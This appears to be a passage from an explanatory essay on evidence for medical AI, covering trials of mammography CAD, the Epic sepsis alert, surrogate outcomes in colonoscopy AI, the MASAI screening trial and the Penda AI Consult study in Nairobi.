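Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a larger study in 2007, using records from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. Fenton's team linked 429,345 mammograms to cancer registries to count the cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that looked normal. Without this follow-up, a study can't measure sensitivity, because it can't count the cancers radiologists missed.

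After the seven facilities adopted CAD, they recalled about 30% more women and did 20% more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, which could easily have been chance. Fenton and colleagues estimated that radiologists using CAD recalled about 157 more women, and sent 15 more for biopsy, for each additional cancer found. Their summary measure was the area under the curve, the probability that radiologists find a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer more suspicious than one without. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, and it was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

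Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which radiologists read 495,818 with CAD. The software made no clear difference to any overall measure of accuracy except the area under the curve, which was lower with CAD.

| Study | CAD | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | Sensitivity |
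|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur and colleagues | Without | 11.4% | 3.5 | Not measured |
| | With | 11.4% | 3.6 | Not measured |
| Fenton and colleagues (seven facilities) | Before | 10.1% | 4.15 | 80.4% |
| | After | 13.2% | 4.20 | 84.0% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Without | 9.1% | 4.1 | 87.3% |
| | With | 8.7% | 4.1 | 85.3% |

The two-point drop in sensitivity in the last study could also be due to chance. A comparison among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, mostly because they worked at some sites that used it and others that didn't, is more worrying. They found 89.6% of cancers without the software and 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup, and because these radiologists read most of their mammograms with CAD, so the ones they read without it may have been unusual.

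### One reader with CAD against two

A large randomised trial, CADET II, seems to contradict these results. British screening centres have two people read each mammogram, which finds more small cancers than one reader does but takes twice the labour. The trial, which Gilbert and colleagues reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested whether one reader with CAD could match two. It enrolled 31,057 women at three English centres, which read the films both ways for 28 of every 30 women. This tested both methods on the same cancers, which makes the comparison precise.

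Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women and the pair recalled 3.4%, a difference of five recalls for every 1,000 women screened.

This result and the American ones can both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. The American studies compared a lone radiologist who had CAD with one who did not. CADET II compared CAD with a second reader, and it had no group in which one person read without either. If a second reader adds a good deal, CAD did too. But if the English readers were skilled enough to find nearly 87% of the cancers on their own, neither the software nor the colleague added much. The trial can't distinguish these cases. The readers also knew that researchers were comparing them, so CADET II is closer to a test of efficacy than the registry studies are.

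Four years later, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the literature in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* and judged the evidence insufficient to answer that question. A health service short of readers could still reasonably have chosen CAD based on CADET II. Most American clinics already used a single reader, so CAD did not replace a second reader there.

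### Why the early gain disappeared

Freer and Ulissey's design could hardly have shown CAD reducing the number of cancers found, because a radiologist who records a decision and then looks at the software's marks can recall more women but has little reason to withdraw a recall. If the radiologist reads a little less carefully the first time because the software will check, the measured gain from CAD will include cancers that an attentive reader would have found alone. The worry is realistic because clinicians in the kidney trial who knew that GPT-5's suggestion was coming did worse on their first answers than the control group. Morton, Whaley and colleagues, in *Screening mammograms*, used the same design on 21,349 mammograms and found a gain of only 7.6% in cancers detected.

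Reader studies are flawed in a different way, because their test sets contain far too many cancers. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit* quotes the radiologist Christoph Lee, who says that a typical set of 240 cases includes about 100 cancers. That is more than 80 times the rate in a screening clinic. Any test set with an unusually high share of sick people hides the burden of false alarms.

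The study with 19 radiologists shows how much it hides. CAD raised the share of cancers flagged by 9.9 points and the share of women without cancer flagged by 7.0 points. In the study set, where a quarter of the women had cancer, that came to about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Among 1,000 women at an ordinary clinic, 5 of whom have cancer, the same changes would give

extra cancers = 5 × 0.099 = 0.5

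extra false alarms = 995 × 0.070 = 70.

That is about 140 false alarms per extra cancer, remarkably close to Fenton's estimate of 157 recalls. (The agreement is partly luck, because the cancers in the study set were harder than usual and the readers flagged far more women than a clinic would.)

Lee adds that radiologists in a reader study look harder because they know the set contains many cancers, and may know that they are competing with a machine. In a clinic, nearly every mammogram is normal and radiologists have more waiting to be read.

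The marks also became less useful outside the laboratory. In the 120-case set, roughly one mark in 20 lay on a cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that in a clinic, under the most optimistic assumption that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to dismiss thousands of false marks and still believe the one on a cancer that he or she had already looked at and passed. Developers couldn't solve this just by setting a stricter threshold, because the program would then mark fewer cancers too.

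Radiologists also changed how they used CAD. A consultant told Yee, in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, that some looked at the marks first and the images afterwards, the reverse of the order FDA had approved. A reader who starts from the marks may search the rest of the image less thoroughly, as the British readers in the eye-tracking study seem to have done. CAD was also much better at spotting calcium deposits than masses. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible mass if the software had not marked it. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh told Yee that radiologists might have become complacent and stopped following up subtle masses.

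CAD's bias toward calcium deposits also affected which cancers it found. Calcium deposits are a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may never spread. Lehman and colleagues found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without, a statistically significant difference. The rate of invasive cancers was 2.9 per 1,000 with CAD and 3.0 without. Some of the extra cancers in the early studies may therefore have been DCIS, which is less dangerous than invasive cancer.

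Payment explains why CAD spread, but not why it failed to help. Lehman and colleagues report that Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. Clinics earned the fee whether or not the marks improved the reading. They also competed for patients, and Lee notes that women worried about cancer may prefer a centre that advertises the newest software. In a commentary on the 2015 study, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*, Fenton asked Congress to end the Medicare benefit. UCLA Health reports that Medicare stopped paying in 2018, twenty years after the approval.

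### The defenders' case

Supporters of CAD had serious objections to the 2007 study. Yee lists several: only 7 of the 43 facilities had used the software, radiologists had read only 7% of the mammograms with it, and different radiologists had read with and without it. Fenton's second large study, published in 2011, covered 1998 to 2006 and again found more false alarms and no better detection of invasive cancer. The radiologist Michael Linver replied that CAD had improved a great deal since then. Others noted that the 2011 study had tested CAD on film, which clinics were replacing with digital images.

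Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argued that CAD would become more important if designers addressed some neglected problems. Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, reviewed 231,221 mammograms in 2008 and found that CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. But Taylor and Potts pooled ten studies in the same year and found a clear increase in recalls and no significant increase in cancers detected.

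Lehman and colleagues designed their study to meet most of these objections. Every mammogram was digital, and 79% were read with CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, to allow for learning, did not change the results. The main remaining weakness is that the study did not assign CAD at random. Radiologists may have used it more for difficult images, and statistical adjustment for age, time since the last mammogram and other recorded factors might not fully correct for that.

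Another objection is that measured sensitivity depends on the method used to measure it. Levman (2013) reviewed the method used in each clinical study. If a radiologist overlooks a small, slow-growing cancer that is then found at the next year's screening, a registry study that follows each woman only until her next mammogram doesn't count that cancer as missed. CAD could have found it a year sooner, to the woman's advantage, without improving the measured sensitivity. The yearly number of cancers found wouldn't rise for long either, since each one found early is one fewer to find later.

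However, if CAD had been finding cancers earlier in this way, fewer should have surfaced between screenings. Lehman and colleagues counted 0.76 such cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the wrong direction. CAD may still have detected slow-growing cancers earlier, but the study provides no evidence that it helped with fast-growing ones.

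The complaint that radiologists misused CAD defends only its efficacy, meaning how well it works under trial conditions. If busy radiologists tend to look at the marks first, that habit affects the results a health service gets from the software. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that training might have changed the habit, but then the claim of benefit should have been about CAD together with the training.

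### Does the parallel reach modern AI?

In February 2022, Lee and Joann Elmore, of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that AI for medical images was following the same path as computer-aided detection (CAD), with good results in reader studies and rapid adoption. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* reports that the FDA could clear a new product on the basis of small reader studies and proof that it was not inferior to existing technology such as CAD. A product could thus reach the market by matching software that had shown no benefit in practice. Lee and Elmore also wanted research on when to show a radiologist the output, regular checks after approval, and clearer rules on who is liable for a missed cancer.

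One argument against the parallel is that today's systems are different in kind. ImageChecker was trained on a few hundred cases and looked for patterns that engineers had specified. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who thinks every mammogram should have an AI reading, points to a 2019 system from New York University that learned from more than a million images. Averaging its estimate with a radiologist's was more accurate than either alone. That result came from a reader study, the kind of evidence that misled people about CAD. But modern AI has also done well in real screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers with no rise in false positives, which no randomised trial had shown for CAD.

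Better software could remove at least one cause of CAD's failure. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, a review, attributes the disappointing results mainly to false prompts, which averaged one to two per case in commercial systems. If a modern system raises far fewer false alarms, radiologists have more reason to take each one seriously. How radiologists use the software remains as difficult a problem as before. Elmore, one of the leaders of PRISM, an American randomised trial of AI in breast screening, wrote in reply to Topol that radiologists usually see the AI's report before they look at the images, so the order that worried CAD's own supporters has become standard.

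Elmore also doubts that the Swedish result applies directly to the United States. Sweden uses two readers, recalls few women and relies mainly on two-dimensional images, whereas American clinics usually have one reader, raise more false alarms and often use three-dimensional images. Some of these differences could make AI more useful in American clinics, and others less. If a lone reader misses more cancers, the AI has more to find, but a reader who already recalls many women may recall still more because of the AI's suggestions. Given the experience with CAD, it makes sense to wait for PRISM before assuming that American clinics will see the Swedish gain, though that experience is weak evidence that they will see none.

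Lee concedes that an algorithm may be out of date by the time a five-year test produces results. He and Elmore propose that insurers pay for new tools on condition that clinics collect data on the results, with regular reviews. That could have worked for CAD. Fenton and colleagues calculated in 2007 that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them with CAD, to measure its effect on sensitivity properly. Based on figures from Lehman and colleagues, American clinics do about 31 million screening mammograms a year, or 750,000 in about nine days. Following the women for a year would have taken longer than collecting the images, but the obstacle was that nobody had made payment depend on the results.

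UCSF's *New Mammography Tools* reports that Benjamin Hyams, Karla Kerlikowske and Rita Redberg recently called for a clear standard for assessing new mammography technology, because its effects on patients and its value for money are still uncertain.

### An alert for sepsis

Hospitals repeated the CAD pattern with a program for predicting sepsis, this time without a controlled study at the outset. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve the chances of survival. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, built a program that calculates each patient's sepsis risk from the record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and told customers that its area under the curve was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program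 before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the scores against outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the program flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of those with sepsis, and about one flagged patient in eight had it. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians, the group an alert could have helped most.

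The Michigan team measured accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether patients at hospitals with the alert did better or worse. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the program to their own patients before using it. That is a fair objection to one hospital's result, but it also means that hospitals couldn't rely on Epic's advertised accuracy to predict their own. Any hospital could have run the Michigan test on its own past records before showing alerts to nurses. In 2022 Epic revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first.

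## Stand-in measures: care processes and extra detections

A hospital that wants to know whether a sepsis alert helps patients could compare deaths with and without it. It is more likely to count how many patients with sepsis got antibiotics within three hours, because it can have that figure by the end of the month. This is a process measure, a measure of the care given. So is the count of clinicians' errors in the 2025 study of AI Consult in Nairobi. A surrogate outcome is a measurement researchers use in place of what matters to patients, such as cancers detected in place of cancer deaths. Much of the randomised evidence for medical AI relies on stand-ins like these.

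### What makes a stand-in trustworthy

A stand-in is trustworthy if changing it reliably changes the outcome it stands for. It isn't enough that the two go together. People with grey hair are more likely to die within ten years than people without it, but hair dye won't help them. A simple formula separates the things that can go wrong:

change in deaths = *s* × *b* + *d*

Here *s* is how much the tool changes the stand-in, *b* is the effect on deaths of each unit of that change, and *d* is the tool's effect on deaths by any other route. A trial that measures only the stand-in gives *s*. Researchers have to get *b* from elsewhere, and they usually assume that *d* is zero.

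The classic failure of a stand-in measure involved heart drugs. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, and gave them either that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient, but they could also set off fatal rhythms, and this harm outweighed any benefit from the suppression.

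Software rarely kills people so directly. Its *d* comes from false alarms, distraction and perhaps lost skill, as at the Polish colonoscopy centres. The bigger doubt is usually about *b*, because the extra cases software finds, or the extra care it prompts, may matter less than average.

### Reminders and alerts

Researchers have studied for decades the gap between improving care and improving patients' outcomes with older decision-support software, mostly reminders, dosing advice and rule-based alerts. In 2005 Amit Garg and colleagues reviewed 100 controlled trials of such software. Clinicians' performance improved in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it (64%), but patients did better in only 7 of the 52 that measured patient outcomes (13%). Developers testing their own software reported success in 74% of trials, compared with 28% for outside evaluators.

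In 2020 Janice Kwan and colleagues pooled 108 trials of clinical decision support software, with more than a million patients. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). Thirty of the trials also reported clinical results, mostly whether patients reached a target such as one for blood pressure. The median improvement in those results was 0.3 percentage points.

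The reminder trials were far too small to rule out a meaningful benefit to patients. Suppose a reminder prompts doctors to give a drug that saves one life for every 50 patients who take it. If the reminder gets the drug to 5.8 more patients in every 100, it saves one life per 860 patients. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, a trial would need about a million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. When earlier trials have already proved that a drug works, the process measure (how many patients get the drug) is therefore better evidence than any count of deaths a hospital could realistically make.

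This reasoning fails if the extra patients differ from those in the drug trials. A doctor who didn't prescribe the drug may have had a good reason, such as the patient's failing kidneys. It also fails if nobody has tested the recommended care. An LLM that comments on whatever appears in the notes will recommend a mixture of proven and unproven care, so the same rate of "appropriate treatment" could reflect a large benefit to patients or almost none.

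### Finding more polyps

AI-assisted colonoscopy is the hardest case because its stand-in measure looks so good. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, small growths that can sometimes turn into cancer. The software analyzes the video and highlights anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, the most common type of precancerous polyp. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* puts the reduction in risk at about 3% for each extra percentage point in the detection rate.

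There is little doubt that detection software improves the surrogate measure, adenoma detection. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. If the 3% rule carried over, this 8-point increase would cut later cancers by about 22%.

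None of the 44 trials counted later cancers, so researchers simulated them. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, modelled ten years in the lives of people aged 60 to 69. Some had a colonoscopy as their first screening test, and others only after a stool test had found hidden blood. The table gives the results per 10,000 people:

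| | First test, without AI | First test, with AI | After stool test, without AI | After stool test, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers within 10 years | 82 | 71 | 582 | 577 |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,282 | 5,226 | 5,308 |

For every 10,000 people whose first test is a colonoscopy, the model predicts that the software would prevent 11 cancers and put about 635 more people in follow-up, or 58 for each cancer prevented. It also predicts 2 fewer deaths, 13 instead of 15. The confidence interval for cancers runs from 43 fewer to 21 more, so the software may not prevent any.

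In 2025 three expert panels reached different conclusions from essentially these figures. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), the *BMJ* panel's guideline, suggested that doctors should not use the software routinely. ESGE's panel suggested using it for screening and follow-up, by 13 votes to 6. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025). The *BMJ* and ESGE panels both called their recommendations weak.

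The two sides disagreed mostly about what patients want. The *BMJ* panel expected most well-informed patients to refuse extra colonoscopies and anxiety for a small and uncertain benefit. The European majority expected them to accept, because avoiding cancer matters more than the unpleasantness of a colonoscopy. According to ESGE, nobody had found a study that asked patients about this choice, so both panels were guessing. Patients probably differ, and someone whose mother died of bowel cancer may weigh 58 follow-ups against one cancer differently from someone who dreads the procedure.

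There is also a factual disagreement about *b*. The 3% rule comes from comparing endoscopists before AI. Clinical experts advising NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, argued that endoscopists with high detection rates have better technique, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). They get a better view of the bowel, so they find more polyps of every kind, including the dangerous ones. The software can mark only what is already on the screen. The experts also worried that it mainly picks up small polyps, and one estimated that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm ever become cancer.

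By rough arithmetic, using the software on 10,000 patients finds at least one adenoma in about 800 more of them. The trials suggest that it finds an advanced polyp, the kind most likely to become cancer, in about 120 more (12.7% of patients with AI, 11.5% without). If the other 680 had only tiny polyps, they would account for less than one future cancer. Nearly all of the 11 prevented cancers would then have to come from the 120, so about one in 11 of those patients would have been heading for cancer within ten years. That is believable, so the benefit depends almost entirely on whether the software really finds more advanced polyps.

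The evidence on that point is mixed. ESGE's pooled figure shows a gain, but its confidence interval only just excludes no effect. NICE's assessors found no statistically significant gain in advanced adenomas for any individual product, though splitting the trials by product leaves fewer patients in each comparison. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites two pooled analyses of 48 trials each that disagree about sessile serrated lesions, flat polyps that are easy to miss and can also become cancer. One found that two products detected more of them, and the other found no significant gain for any product.

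A newer trial found limited benefit from the software for skilled endoscopists. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan at centres that already found many adenomas. Detection with the software was no worse than without it, but rose significantly only among patients with a positive stool test. The increase came from very small adenomas, and those patients then needed more frequent check-ups under American guidelines.

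However, the simulation may understate the software's benefit because it covers only ten years. Small adenomas often take more than a decade to become cancers, so some of the benefit of removing them would come later. Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the American guideline, was confident that AI would lead to "more polyps removed and more colonoscopies" but less sure how much cancer it would prevent, according to *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* in Becker's ASC.

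### Overdiagnosis and lead time

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient, such as a polyp that would never have become cancer. Further tests can correct a false positive, but a biopsy confirms an overdiagnosed breast cancer, because it is a cancer. The woman then has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy. Neither she nor her doctors can ever find out that the treatment was unnecessary, and she may reasonably believe that screening saved her life.

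Estimates of overdiagnosis from mammography vary widely. Allegretto reports in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* that a study of more than 57,000 women in the British screening programme put overdiagnosis at 3.7% of the cancers found at screening. In 2012, an independent British panel estimated 11% or 19%, depending on which cancers it counted in the total.

Lead time is how much earlier a diagnosis comes because of screening. Suppose a woman would notice a lump at 64 and die of the cancer at 68. If screening finds the cancer at 61 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 68 but survives seven years after diagnosis instead of four. In a group of such women, five-year survival would rise from 0% to 100% even though no one lived longer. Overdiagnosis also raises survival rates, because it adds patients who were never going to die of their cancer.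 Researchers therefore compare deaths among everyone offered screening, rather than survival among those diagnosed.

When a new tool finds more cancers, some of the extra ones would have surfaced later, and others, the overdiagnosed ones, never would have. Follow-up can partly separate the two groups, because early detection reduces the number of cancers found in later years and overdiagnosis doesn't.

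### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of this for modern AI is the MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, commercial software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

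The trial's first results concerned cancers found at screening. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that Sánchez notes could still have been due to chance (P = 0.052). In the whole trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). These results did not show whether finding the extra cancers benefited patients.

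Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Doctors diagnose these cancers, which screening did not detect, before the next scheduled mammogram or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
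| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was a rate 20% higher, or a ratio of 1.20. The top of the interval is just below that, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The true effect could be anything from a cut of about a third to a rise of 18%, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

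The last three rows of the table all favour AI and deserve some weight, but they describe overlapping groups of the same women, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The researchers presented them as descriptions and did not claim that any difference was statistically significant. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the largest one, 43 against 59, would arise by chance about one time in nine.

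Sensitivity did improve significantly, but it is a weaker result than it looks. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. MASAI's radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The interval cancers come to about 82 and 93, so the two sensitivities are

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

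If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity would therefore have appeared even if all 76 were overdiagnoses.

The 76 extra cancers were almost certainly not all overdiagnoses. Of these, 53 were invasive, and the rest were in situ, the type that the older CAD software had also found more of. None of the increase in in situ cancers came from the lowest grade, which is the least likely to do harm. A European Cancer Prevention Organization panel on cancer screening argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit and not overdiagnosis, since most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness supports that argument, but their small size adds little, because harmless cancers and dangerous ones caught early are both small. The fall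 in interval cancers accounts for about 11 of the 76. The remaining 65 or so would have turned up either at the next screening or never, and only the cancers found in later rounds can show how many belong to each group.

### "Cut by 12%"

A ratio of 0.88 is a 12% reduction, the figure most news coverage used. AusDoc put it in a headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners reported that women who had an AI-assisted mammogram were 12% less likely to be diagnosed with breast cancer in the following years. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases", which is wrong. HealthDay reported the result correctly in its title, *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading* (2026).

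Twelve per cent is the trial's best single estimate, but the reports were wrong to present it as something the software had done, because the estimate is compatible with no effect. In absolute terms, it is one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened. The reports also passed over the trial's firmest finding, that a programme can cut its readings by nearly half and keep interval cancers within the margin, which matters a great deal in a country short of radiologists.

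Pickover (2026) made a similar slip about two British trials in March 2026, writing in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* that AI can "significantly improve breast cancer screening outcomes". In one of the trials, MIA, the improved outcome was a 10.4% increase in cancers detected.

### Interval cancers, large cancers and deaths

Interval cancers are a better stand-in than cancers detected, because a tool can't reduce them through overdiagnosis. A cancer that would never have caused symptoms would rarely have become an interval cancer. Interval cancers also tend to grow faster than those found at screening, and more women die of them. If AI clearly reduced them, it would be finding some of the cancers that harm women.

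Fewer interval cancers would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Doctors cure many interval cancers, so finding one at screening instead often changes the woman's treatment but not whether she survives. Others have already spread by the time a mammogram could reveal them, and for those women the software would lead to an earlier diagnosis but not a longer life.

Some trials now combine several stand-ins. ScreenTrustMRI, also in Sweden, invited women whose mammograms radiologists had judged normal but whose AI score put them in the top 6.9% for risk. It randomly assigned those who joined to have an MRI scan or not. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* defines the main outcome as having, within 27 months, an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction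 Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had the scan.

An effect that big is very unlikely to be due to chance, and since the outcome leaves out small cancers that have not spread, overdiagnosis can't easily explain it. But lead time can contribute. A tumour that an MRI scan finds at 10 mm counts as a success even if the woman would have done just as well with a diagnosis at 16 mm. The randomised comparison was between MRI and no MRI, so it shows that scanning helps detection in women this software selects, but not that the software selects better than a radiologist or a measure of breast density would.

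### The case for relying on stand-ins

Trials that count deaths are often impractical in screening. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years, and AI prevented one in 20 of those deaths. A trial would need to follow about 1.5 million women in each group for a decade to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction. Anyone who accepts only deaths as evidence would in effect reject every modest improvement in screening, including any that would prevent deaths.

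The argument is good when earlier trials have already established *b* for the same kind of change. Mammography comes close. Randomised trials from the 1960s onwards found about a fifth fewer breast cancer deaths among women invited to screening, so a tool that finds more invasive cancers of the same kinds at the same stages very probably saves some lives. The number is less certain, because treatment has improved since those trials and may have reduced the added benefit of early detection. The argument is weaker for colonoscopy. Removing polyps prevents cancer, but the extra polyps that AI finds are not representative of those that earlier studies showed were worth removing.

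Stand-in measures can also support a modest claim more easily than an ambitious one. If the claim is that AI can replace one of two readers for most mammograms, the programme needs only to show that nothing important got worse. If detection rose, specificity stayed the same and interval cancers stayed within the margin, it's hard to see how deaths could have risen much. A claim that AI-supported screening saves lives also requires an estimate of *b*.

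A health service can also start using a tool based on a surrogate and then measure the outcome, as NICE has done for colonoscopy. Its March 2026 guidance lets NHS hospitals use six AI products for four years, on condition that the companies collect evidence on several points, including how many patients develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. NICE's assessors put the probability that any of the products is cost-effective at about 50%. NICE's public announcement, *New AI tools could help save lives*, is accurate, provided readers notice the word "could". One study is already counting the cancers, and NICE may withdraw its approval if the companies don't produce the data.

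## Trials that measured what happened to patients

Researchers can check a stand-in measure by also counting what happens to patients when clinicians use the same tool. They have done this for AI Consult, software that comments on clinicians' notes at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI counted clinicians' errors. A year later Agweyu and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the tool, which counted patients whose treatment failed.

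### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues, the Penda and OpenAI team, examined 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians then read the notes from 5,666 of the visits, without knowing who had used the tool, and rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. After an introductory month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (in about 29% of visits instead of 35%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (in about 49% instead of 57%).

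The physicians often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. When two of them judged the same treatment, their agreement was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But they didn't know which group each note came from, and random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so their disagreement can't explain the result.

A bigger worry is that the reviewers saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record, so some of the improvement may come from clinicians documenting visits more fully without conducting them any differently. The largest gain, 32% fewer errors, was in history-taking, where a fuller note most directly raises the score.

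Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily have been chance, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients. These calls were the study's main evidence about patients' health. Yet *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, published by Devex, reports that people in global health who had waited years for evidence on outcomes saw the error figures as a turning point.

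### The same tool in a trial

Agweyu's team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult switched on or off, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. The patients, callers and physicians did not know which officers had the tool, so their hopes for it could not affect the count.

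Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. In the first group, 14 patients were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the second.

The notes improved, as they had in 2025. A panel of family physicians rated 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Measures of specific decisions differed little. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it, and the panel judged the decision correct for 42% and 46%, respectively. There was also no clear difference in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children. The fever group had only 315 patients, so the trial could have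 missed a real improvement in prescribing, but there is no sign in these figures that prescribing improved as much as the notes did.

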